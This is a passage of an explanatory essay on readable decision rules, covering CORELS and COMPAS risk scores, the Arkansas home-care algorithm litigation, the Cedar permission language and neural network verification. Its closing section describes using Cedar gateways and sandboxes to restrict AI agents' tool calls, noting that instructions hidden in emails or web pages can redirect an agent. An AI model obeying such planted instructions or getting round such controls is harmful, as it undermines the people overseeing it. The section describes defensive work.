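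The search ends when no partial lists are left to extend. By then, CORELS has either evaluated each possible list or proved that it cannot beat the winner, which guarantees that no better list exists. The full search examined 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

The certificate applies only to lists made from the chosen conditions, at the chosen penalty, on the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the list will work for next year's defendants.

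### Checking the list and the score

A judge could memorise the rule list and predict its output without a calculator. A defendant has no way to recalculate a COMPAS score.

Faults are also easier to find in the list than in COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues' opening example misprints the ages in the second rule as 21-23, and Rudin repeats the mistake. Angelino and colleagues' results give 21-22, which must be correct because the next age band is 23-25. A 23-year-old with two priors would get a "yes" from the misprinted list and a "no" from the correct one. Anyone can find this mistake by comparing the two versions, whereas uncovering the discrepancy in COMPAS's treatment of age took a statistical reconstruction.

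The learned list also has an odd feature. A woman with two priors gets a "no" at 20, a "yes" at 21 and a "no" again at 23, because the rule for the youngest adults covers only men. CORELS doesn't penalize this pattern, since its objective counts only errors and rules. Experiments would be needed to find out whether readers notice such things in practice.

A reader can prove some properties of the list just by reading it. The list does not mention race. An additional prior never changes a "yes" to a "no", because the rule for young men ignores priors, and anyone aged 21 or 22 who goes from three priors to four still gets a "yes" under another rule. Nobody outside the agencies and the company can check whether COMPAS has similar properties.

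Changing the list is easy too. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and priors, CORELS found the same list in all ten runs:

```
more than 3 priors              -> yes
under 25 with 2 or 3 priors     -> yes
anyone else                     -> no
```

This version no longer uses sex, and its accuracy was again comparable to COMPAS's. A woman with two priors now gets the same prediction at every age below 25. Editing a list by hand would invalidate its certificate of optimality, but rerunning CORELS takes about a minute.

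### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because if it matched everywhere, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may use different information from the model. For example, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, an explanation that uses race could reproduce COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS itself doesn't use race.

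Decision-makers also need to combine a score with facts that are not in the database. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider the seriousness of the offence separately.

Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with the rule list's three inputs.

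Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data whose columns have a clear meaning. Many people accept the drawbacks of opaque models because they expect greater accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

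Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Companies have little incentive to do this voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a list of three rules.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set:

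`R(F, f*, ε) = { f in F such that L(f) <= L(f*) + ε }`

F is the class of models being considered, f* is the best of them, L measures error, and ε is a small tolerance. The set contains every model that is almost as good as the best one. If list B were the best model in the invented example, a tolerance of 0.01 would be just enough to include list A.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains at least one simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains the idea geometrically, treating each model as a point, with similar models close together. If the set of good models is large enough to contain whole balls of points, and simple models are spread densely enough that every ball contains one, then some simple models are also good.

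The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the recorded features only partly determine them. Noise makes complex models more likely to fit accidents of the training data, so analysts have to choose a simpler class of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are nearly optimal, on 19 datasets. The ratio fell as the decision trees and linear models became more complex. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents the noise explanation as one theory of why the Rashomon effect is so common.

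Reoffending fits the theory well, since a criminal record leaves out most of what will happen to a person over the next two years. But the theory doesn't guarantee a simple model for every problem, because a large Rashomon set doesn't help if no simple model comes close to any of the good ones.

When there are many good models, they can also give different predictions for the same person. At a penalty of 0.005, seven of the ten CORELS runs produced three rules, and the other three added a rule predicting "yes" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. A 24-year-old with two priors would therefore get a "no" from seven lists and a "yes" from three, even though any two runs shared most of their training data. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that suits them best, but the choice could reasonably seem arbitrary to the 24-year-old.

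### Where readability costs accuracy

Recent tests on predictions from tables partly support Rudin. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified TabICL, a large network already trained to make such predictions, so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. Across 55 datasets, the modified versions were right 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. A user can see which cases influenced a prediction and by how much, but a network still determines which cases count as similar, so the modified versions are less readable than a rule list.

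Short, traditional models do much worse on some tables. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods by macro F1, a measure of classification quality that gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. These are the results for four of its seven datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
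| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

XGBoost, an opaque method, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A simple model comes within 0.03 of it on AD and CR, but the decision tree is 0.19 behind on GE. XNNTab almost closes that gap, but it is a neural network with an extra component that turns its internal signals into features people can interpret. The paper describes it as fully interpretable, although following it takes more work than reading three rules.

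Readable models can also take more computing time to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". A few extra minutes or hours of training matter little for a tool that courts will use for years.

Images and sound are harder, because a single pixel or sound sample has no useful meaning by itself. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more here and that deep learning has large advantages. Angelino and colleagues say CORELS is not designed for raw images. Text is hard for a similar reason: a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and a short list of rules about individual words misses most of that context.

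For images, Rudin suggests building some readability into the network. One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. The comparisons are part of the model's calculation, not an explanation added later. However, the measure of similarity is also learned, so a reader who sees two matching heads still doesn't know which details made them match.

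### Accuracy first

Northpointe defended COMPAS mainly by its results, arguing that the score predicts reoffending accurately regardless of race. More generally, someone could argue that the people affected by a decision benefit more from fewer mistakes than from a readable formula. If an opaque model were right two percentage points more often, it would make 200 fewer mistakes in 10,000 cases.

Rudin's proposed rule allows for this, since it bans a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often opaque models perform better. The evidence favours Rudin for predicting reoffending in Broward County, but the case that opaque models are more accurate is much stronger for images and for tables like GE.

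Rudin also discusses the argument that secrecy stops people from gaming a score, and replies that a well-designed score can be gamed only by doing what it is meant to encourage. This reply works for priors, because a person can keep the number down only by avoiding new offences. It works less well for COMPAS's questionnaire, which includes questions such as how often a person has barely enough money to get by. A defendant who knew the weights could give a more favourable answer.

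Northpointe also objected that a branch-and-bound algorithm is neither simple nor interpretable. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answer that only the finished model needs to be simple. This seems right for checking a prediction, though checking the certificate does require trusting the search program.

### Readable rules can be unfair or rest on bad data

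*Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Angelino and colleagues found that the rule list, like COMPAS, had a much higher false positive rate for black people, although race is not one of its inputs. The list uses age and previous crimes, and black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more previous crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). Rudin and colleagues found that even a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

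The list makes it easier to see where the difference comes from, but not whether it is acceptable, which depends partly on what a prior measures. If police arrest people in some neighbourhoods more readily than in others for the same behaviour, the number of priors reflects policing as well as crime. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure than arrests or charges, but they lacked complete conviction records. They also do not recommend using the three-rule list, and say that no court decision should depend only on age and criminal history.

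The Florida data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, so the data included over 40% too many reoffenders. Removing the extra reoffenders would lower their share from 46% to about 38%. Predicting that no one would reoffend would then be right about 62% of the time, not far below the 66.5% that the rule lists achieved on the uncorrected data.

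The correction could also change the rules. Suppose 55% of the people covered by one rule appear to have reoffended. If the extra reoffenders are spread evenly, the true figure is about 47%, and the rule should predict "no" instead of "yes". Nobody could discover this error by reading the list, and the certificate would still be valid for the faulty data.

People can also misapply simple public formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, a published risk score with only nine factors, has led to a lawsuit over miscalculations in serious criminal cases. Openly written rules can also contain errors themselves, as they did for people in Arkansas who depended on home care.

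## The written rules that cut home care in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a fixed set of rules to decide how much home care some disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Someone who knew the rules, which did not involve a neural network, could apply them on paper. The rules still cut the hours of thousands of people, in some cases because of software errors, and the officials in charge could not explain the rules.

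The scheme, ARChoices, pays carers to help with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and eating. Its recipients have disabilities severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. It had about 8,800 recipients in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

### From answers to hours

Until 2013, a state nurse visited applicants, asked each about 30 questions and decided their hours of home care. According to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' handout for recipients, the questionnaire grew to more than 280 questions in 2013, but the nurse still decided; from 2016 the nurse only recorded the answers, and an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) determined the hours. State officials said the old method invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that there was no evidence of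 this, as Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

RUGs comes from interRAI, an international non-profit coalition of health researchers. It runs about 60 of the answers through a kind of flowchart and puts the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Its designer, Brant Fries, told a federal court that the rules filled 17 pages of code in "a very basic language that any programmer can understand" (quoted in Calo and Citron, *The Automated Administrative State*, 2020). Fries also said that statistical software had searched thousands of possibilities for the best explanation of why one person's care costs more than another's. So a computer search helped shape these rules, as it did the CORELS rule list, but the result was a text with named conditions.

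Many of the answers are scores from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The miniature below uses items from the real assessment, but its groups, cut-offs and hours are invented:

```
need = bed mobility + getting on and off the toilet
       + toilet use + eating

ventilator or intravenous feeding  -> group 1, 45 hours a week
cerebral palsy and need >= 14      -> group 2, 35 hours
pneumonia                          -> group 3, 25 hours
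need >= 14                         -> group 4, 30 hours
anyone else                        -> group 5, 20 hours
```

The first line that applies decides the group. For example, a woman with cerebral palsy who needs extensive help (a score of 4) with the first three tasks and supervision (2) with eating has a need of 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14. She isn't on a ventilator or intravenous feeding, so the second line puts her in group 2, with 35 hours. If the assessor gives her a 3 instead of a 4 for toilet use, her need is 13, so the last line applies and she gets 20 hours.

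Lecher found the same sensitivity in the real rules. For some people, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. Fries answered that some people will always be near a cut-off.

The miniature also has a fault. Someone without cerebral palsy whose need is 14 gets 30 hours, but only 25 after catching pneumonia. Swapping the third and fourth lines fixes this, since pneumonia then either adds five hours or makes no difference. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, says the real rules could also cut someone's hours after an illness such as pneumonia. Fries denies this and says the algorithm accounts for such cases.

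The flowchart only assigns each person to a group. The state chose the number of hours for each group. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. A reader could have followed every step from answers to hours without finding out why a group received 32 hours rather than 40.

### Who could explain the cuts

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of home care a week for years, the most her scheme allowed. In 2016 an assessor typed in her answers and the computer returned 32. Her condition had not improved, and the assessor could not tell her what had changed. Other nurses told De Liban, "It's not me; it's the computer."

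The director of the division that ran ARChoices and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm either, and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Axios reports in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that De Liban also found the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

The paperwork for the new scheme gave the public little warning. In the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement*, the same director said that merging two older schemes into ARChoices would make administration more efficient, and did not mention an algorithm. The rule itself, as reproduced in Justia's *Arkansas Administrative Code*, gives the department's nurse the final decision on the services in a recipient's care plan.

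A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours, but the state produced no data on the size of the losses or gains.

### A calculation by hand

In May 2016, Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the department in federal court on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease. De Liban learned that there was an algorithm only after filing the case. At the trial that October, he asked Fries to sort Jacobs's assessment into a group by hand. Fries did, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

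The software company, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of RUGs that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated in a report to the state that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, which would be roughly 1,600 people. He does not consider it an error and called the choice between the two versions a "very, very marginal call", though his report judged the one with diabetes a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. New York also uses the version without diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them. Its president called this "an error on our part".

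By the time of the trial, the rules had governed a public scheme for almost ten months. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, write that the failure to correctly assess conditions such as cerebral palsy emerged only after a careful examination of the code and its documentation during the litigation.

The case undermines the premise that people read the same text the machine runs. Fries knew the published design, but the company had to translate it into its own software and made the mistakes in the translation. Someone could have read all 17 pages of the original without finding either mistake. An easy precaution would have been to run the designer's version and the company's version on a few hundred old assessments before the launch and compare the results.

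That precaution would also work for a neural network, because people can compare two outputs without understanding how they were produced. The written rules helped once Fries's answer differed from the computer's, because people could then trace the difference to a named condition, estimate how many recipients it affected, and say what the software should do instead. If two networks had given different answers for Jacobs, people would have had two large sets of parameters to compare. No one could have recalculated the nurses' decisions either, because the nurses had no written formula.

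The two faults can't explain all the cuts, since 47% of recipients lost hours. Many people must have lost hours because the rules worked as designed or because an assessor scored them differently. De Liban's broader complaint was that the state allowed too few hours, which correcting the code would not have changed.

### What the courts ordered

The federal judge, D. P. Marshall Jr., never banned the algorithm, although Calo and Citron write that a federal court did. The docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) shows that in July 2016 he dismissed Ledgerwood's claims, ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's hours during the case, and refused to stop use of the assessment tool. In November he ruled that the state had not given Jacobs adequate notice of the reasons for cutting her hours. He rejected her claim that the scheme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning ones that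 people can find out. Jacobs died a week after the judgment, aged 90.

The state then began sending recipients lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and kept using the algorithm. Seven recipients sued in a state court in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. The court issued a temporary order protecting their hours, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, Griffen found that its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change.

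Both judgments therefore concerned what the state had told people, not whether the rules measured need correctly. The department issued an emergency rule within days of Griffen's order, and Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court later overturned the contempt finding. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new recipients were waiting for any hours of care because the department said it had no approved way to assess them without the algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A legislative panel approved the algorithm again that September after five public hearings, although the panel's chairman said RUGs was "not the system we want".

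Simpler rules are easier to check, but they can be just as harsh. Arkansas replaced RUGs in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought RUGs, describes the new system as technically simpler but says it found 30% of recipients ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The state paid $460,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit by three of the people affected, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

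### Access, expertise, time and authority

Readable rules could protect people in Arkansas only if somebody was also able to obtain them, understand them, spend time on them and get them changed.

Access has to include the software actually in use and the answers entered into it, as well as the published design. Arkansas disclosed the calculation only after the lawsuit began. Idaho built its own formula for allocating care money and refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Crawford and Schultz report that in a Texas case about software that rated teachers, the company eventually let one expert inspect its system at the company's office, on a company laptop, with only pen and paper for notes.

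Even good rules can't correct wrong answers on the assessment form. One Arkansas assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A programmer checking the code would see a valid entry, and only someone who knew the recipient or the purpose of the question would notice the mistake. Similar complaints continue. Dow (2026), a disabled writer, cites an NBC News report on care cuts in Nebraska in which families describe assessments full of errors.

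Even the officials who heard appeals in Idaho said that questioning the formula's result was beyond their authority and expertise. Fries accepts that most people would struggle to understand RUGs but doesn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher, arguing that at some point the public has to trust that experts have found a sensible method. The comparison is weak, because the owner of a washing machine can tell it is faulty when the clothes are still dirty. Dobbs could tell that 32 hours were too few for her, but not whether the computer had miscalculated or the state had decided to give people like her fewer hours.

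Time was a further obstacle. The federal court awarded Legal Aid of Arkansas $83,787, including costs, for 378.9 hours of work. Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that this was about half of what Legal Aid had asked for. Most of that work was presumably legal argument, not reading code, but without it Fries would not have been in court to check Jacobs's result. Reviewing the very large programs that AI systems can write would take far longer than reading 17 pages. A recipient without a lawyer had to appeal within 30 days, or within 10 to keep their existing hours of care during the appeal. Of 196 people who appealed during one period, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure.

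A person who wins an appeal gets benefits back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else, as Tech Policy Press points out. Authority over the Arkansas rules was also divided. Griffen could stop the state from using them but did not redesign them. Federal officials told the state it could not go back to letting nurses decide, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The company could change the code, but no court order applied to it because the recipients had sued only the state. In December 2017, more than a year after Fries's calculation, a state official still believed the software was not counting diabetes.

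## Cedar, a permission language limited so that machines can check it

The Arkansas rules were explicit, but nobody had an automatic way to check whether an illness could ever reduce someone's hours. Cedar is designed to make this kind of check possible. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, created this open-source language for stating who may do what in a piece of software. Its designers left out loops and many other common features so that a computer can compare two sets of Cedar rules and either prove that they allow the same things or produce a case where they differ.

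A Python program is explicit too, but permissions written in one can be hard to check. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a to-do-list application called TinyTodo with its permissions written in ordinary code. Four nested tests refuse a request if the user is not an administrator, not the list's owner, not a reader and not an editor, and a programmer could easily drop one "not". An auditor who wants to know whether editors can do everything that readers can do has to read the whole application's code.

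### Permit and forbid

In Cedar, the programmer takes the permissions out of the application and writes them as separate rules. These three are slightly shortened from TinyTodo's:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"CreateList", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when { principal in resource.readers ||
       principal in resource.editors };

forbid (principal in Team::"interns",
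        action == Action::"CreateList", resource);
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the thing they want to use. The symbol `||` means "or". The first rule lets anyone create a list, the second lets a list's readers and editors see it, and the third stops interns from creating lists. The word `in` also covers indirect membership, so a member of a team within the interns' team counts as an intern.

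Cedar refuses a request unless some permit rule applies, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule:

`allowed = (at least one permit applies) and (no forbid applies)`

| Request | Permit applies | Forbid applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee creates a list | yes | no | allowed |
| An intern creates a list | yes | yes | refused |
| An intern reads a list shared with interns | yes | no | allowed |
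| An employee deletes a list | no | no | refused |

The order of Cedar's rules makes no difference, so a reader never has to look for a misplaced line like the pneumonia rule in the miniature version of the Arkansas rules. But to predict a decision, the reader also has to look up who belongs to which team.

If a rule causes an error, for example because it refers to a misspelt attribute, Cedar ignores that rule, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar*. This is safe for a permit rule, since ignoring it can only make Cedar refuse too much, but a forbid rule with an error no longer forbids anything. Cedar therefore comes with an optional validator, which reports such mistakes in advance by comparing the rules with a schema that lists the application's types of user, action and resource.

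### Does the new rule allow anything the old one refused?

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that offers a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited edition. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only when such an order has more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter.

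Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both versions into logical formulas. Each fact about the request becomes an unknown with a fixed type. Here, `q` is the number of items, a 64-bit whole number, and `L` is true if the order includes a limited edition. Group memberships, which this example doesn't need, become unknown functions from a user to a set of teams. The compiler joins the parts of each rule with "and", and puts "not" in front of an exception:

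```
old = q >= 50 and not L
new = q >= 50 and not (L and q > 200)
```

The compiler then passes `new and not old` to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Written out, the question is:

`q >= 50  and  (not L or q <= 200)  and  (q < 50 or L)`

The first part requires at least 50 items, so the last part can be true only if `L` is true. The middle part then requires at most 200 items. The new rule therefore allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, and the old rule allowed none of these discounts. AWS gives an order of 73 items as an example.

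Cedar also checks the reverse, whether the old rule allowed anything that the new one refuses. For `old and not new` to be true, `L` must be false, because the old rule requires it. There must also be either fewer than 50 items, which the old rule excludes, or a true `L`. No values satisfy the formula, so Cedar reports the new rule as "more permissive".

Testing could have missed this, because `q` alone has about 18 billion billion possible values and a tester might try only 10, 60 and 500 items with an ordinary product. With the solver, an engineer can change the rules and see the effect on every possible request before the new rules are used.

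Teams inside teams make the translation harder. Suppose a condition requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. This is impossible in a real organisation, but a solver without that constraint would treat it as possible and raise a false alarm. Cutler and colleagues prevent this by requiring that no team be inside itself. They impose the requirement only on the users, teams and other items that the rules being compared refer to, because a formula about all teams would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case. The set of items is always finite, and they prove that constraining it is enough to avoid both false alarms and missed differences.

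They also timed comparisons for TinyTodo and for imitations of the permission systems of GitHub and Google Drive. In each, they split every rule that covered a list of actions into one rule per action. Translating and solving took 45 to 120 milliseconds, depending on the application. They then added an action nested under an old one. The original rules covered the new action but the split rules did not, and finding this difference took 55 to 134 milliseconds. These examples are small (one version of the Google Drive rules has four rules and a template), so we can infer little from these times about a company with thousands of rules.

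### What no checker can decide

A similar tool for Python could not work for every program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property. A permission check in Python shows why:

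```
def allow(user, document):
    run(p)
    return True
```

Here `p` is any program. The function lets everyone in, including strangers, if `p` finishes, and lets nobody in if `p` runs forever. A tool that could always determine whether a permission check ever admits a stranger could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

People can still prove things about particular Python programs despite Rice's theorem, and a tool that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be useful. Cedar avoids the theorem's limit by allowing only programs that finish. It has no general loops, stores nothing between requests, multiplies numbers only by constants, and offers only simple text matching.

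A language can be domain-specific and still be hard for machines to check. Rego, a popular language for the same job as Cedar, is based on Datalog, a query language with recursive rules. Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so a comparison tool like Cedar's would be difficult to build for Rego. In exchange, Rego users can write more powerful searches and define their own ways of combining rules.

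The Web standards body W3C recommended a similar trade in *The Rule of Least Power* (2006). It advises choosing the least powerful language suitable for publishing information, constraints or programs on the Web, so that others can reuse them. Mendelsohn, one of its two editors, later agreed that it was never meant as a principle for every design. The reasoning still fits Cedar well, because analyzing its rules with a tool is another way of reusing them.

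### Checking the checker

A proof about a Cedar rule is of little use if the software that applies the rule works differently, as the software in Arkansas did. Cedar's developers therefore test their software against a separate model every day.

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote two versions of Cedar's core. One is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language in which programmers can also write proofs that a computer checks. The other is the fast version that customers run, which has 15,693 lines of Rust, including parts that the model leaves out. They proved in Lean that forbid always overrides permit, that the order of rules doesn't matter, and that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error. While working on the proofs, they found four faults in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

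A test program connects the two versions by generating millions of random rules and requests and checking that both give the same answers. This and related random tests found 21 more faults. For example, the versions gave different lengths for the same text, because length can mean the number of bytes, code points or visible characters. The developers removed the length feature after deciding it would confuse people more than help them.

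Random testing also missed at least nine faults. One was in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that decides whether someone belongs to a group. Before the developers fixed it, someone could have had a valid proof that interns cannot create lists while running software that handled group membership wrongly. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* states that the developers have since proved the translation into formulas correct, so results "exactly match" how rules behave in production. The last step of that claim, from the Lean model to the Rust code, still depends on testing.

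### Questions that are easy for one kind of model and hard for another

Rice's theorem gives Cedar no advantage over a typical neural network. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so questions about it can be decidable too. The important comparison is then how long those questions take to answer.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares three questions across decision trees, linear models and neural networks with several layers. All inputs are yes-or-no facts. Suppose a linear model grants a discount if 3a + 2b + c + d is at least 4, and a customer has a and b but not c or d. The score is 5, so the customer gets the discount.

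- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision? Here it is one, since losing a reduces the score to 2.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Here it is a and b together, since a alone gives only 3.
- If only some facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? If a is true and nothing else is known, the answer is seven out of eight.

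With four facts, anyone can try all the combinations. With hundreds, a computer needs a shortcut, and whether one exists depends on the form of the model:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest guarantee | hard | easy | hardest |
| Counting the yeses | easy | hard | hard |

A question is "easy" if some method can answer it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows such a method for the hard questions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

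For a linear model, a computer can sort the facts by weight and change the most influential first. This answers the first two questions but not the third, which requires counting the many combinations that can reach the threshold. Counting is easy in a tree. If a branch ending in yes leaves five facts untested, it accounts for 2^5 = 32 combinations, and the computer adds up the counts for all such branches. But finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard even for a tree. The facts tested along one customer's branch guarantee the decision, but a smaller set might guarantee it across several branches.

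Questions about the network are never easier to answer than questions about the other two, which supports the case for readable models. However, neither of the simpler forms is best for every question, so an auditor has to know which questions matter before choosing between them. The comparison also measures time relative to each model's size. An alarm that sounds when an odd number of 30 sensors are on needs a tree with over a billion leaves, but a network can compute it with 30 units, so an easy question about the tree could take longer to answer than a hard one about the network.

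Comparing two Cedar policies is hard in this sense. A Cedar condition can combine yes-or-no attributes in any way, so the comparison is at least as difficult as comparing two arbitrary logical formulas. It takes milliseconds because people write short, simple policies, but the theory doesn't guarantee that speed.

### Networks can be verified too

Someone could therefore reply that a network doesn't need to be readable if a computer can prove that it is safe. The two-unit alarm network from the start shows how such a proof works:

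`f(a, b) = relu(a + b) - 2*relu(a + b - 1)`

Suppose two sensors that should be off can each send any value from 0 to 0.4. Then their sum, a + b, is at most 0.8, so the first unit returns at most 0.8 and the second returns 0. The output never reaches 1, the level that sounds the alarm. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

If the sensors can send up to 0.6, the first unit can return up to 1.2 and the second may or may not be active. Taking the limits separately gives a maximum output of 1.2, which is too high. The verifier finds the true maximum of 1 by considering two cases, one with the second unit active and one with it inactive. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could in principle require about 10^90. Verifiers have to rule out most of these without examining them.

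In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for 45 small networks from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Their solver, Reluplex, proved that most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Some of their proofs took hours.

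Later verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, far more than the racing network that Verma and colleagues considered out of reach in 2018. But for images, these verifiers usually check a much narrower property, that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will alter its label. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign therefore doesn't apply to other photographs.

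The drone networks could be checked for a broader property because each input was a named quantity. A verifier can't check a similar property for all pictures of stop signs because nobody has a formula that separates them from all other pictures. Cedar shares the drone networks' advantage because its rules refer to interns and lists by name. A network with named inputs could have much of this advantage too, but an engineer who found a fault would still have to retrain the network instead of editing a line.

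### Limiting what AI agents may do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts by calling software tools, for example to issue a refund. Since late 2025, AWS has used Cedar to restrict these calls without trying to verify the model. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that the Cedar rules don't permit. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS treats the model as untrusted because a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a web page can change what it does. An auditor checks the rules around the model, which remains opaque.

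The rules can only check the information they receive. In one version of the discount example, the customer must also have platinum status, which comes from the login system, so the model can't alter it. The number of items comes from the model's own call. Cedar will refuse a discount if the model reports 40 items but allow one if the model wrongly reports 50, so the discount tool itself has to catch that mistake.

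NVIDIA's OpenShell is also adopting Cedar, to restrict agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, lists decidable comparison of policies among the reasons. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool that checks every system operation in a script against a Cedar policy, whether a person or an agent wrote the script.

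Agents have also exposed a drawback of Cedar's limits. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can cap a single transfer at $5,000 but not the total of several transfers. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis does not cover rules that use this feature, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

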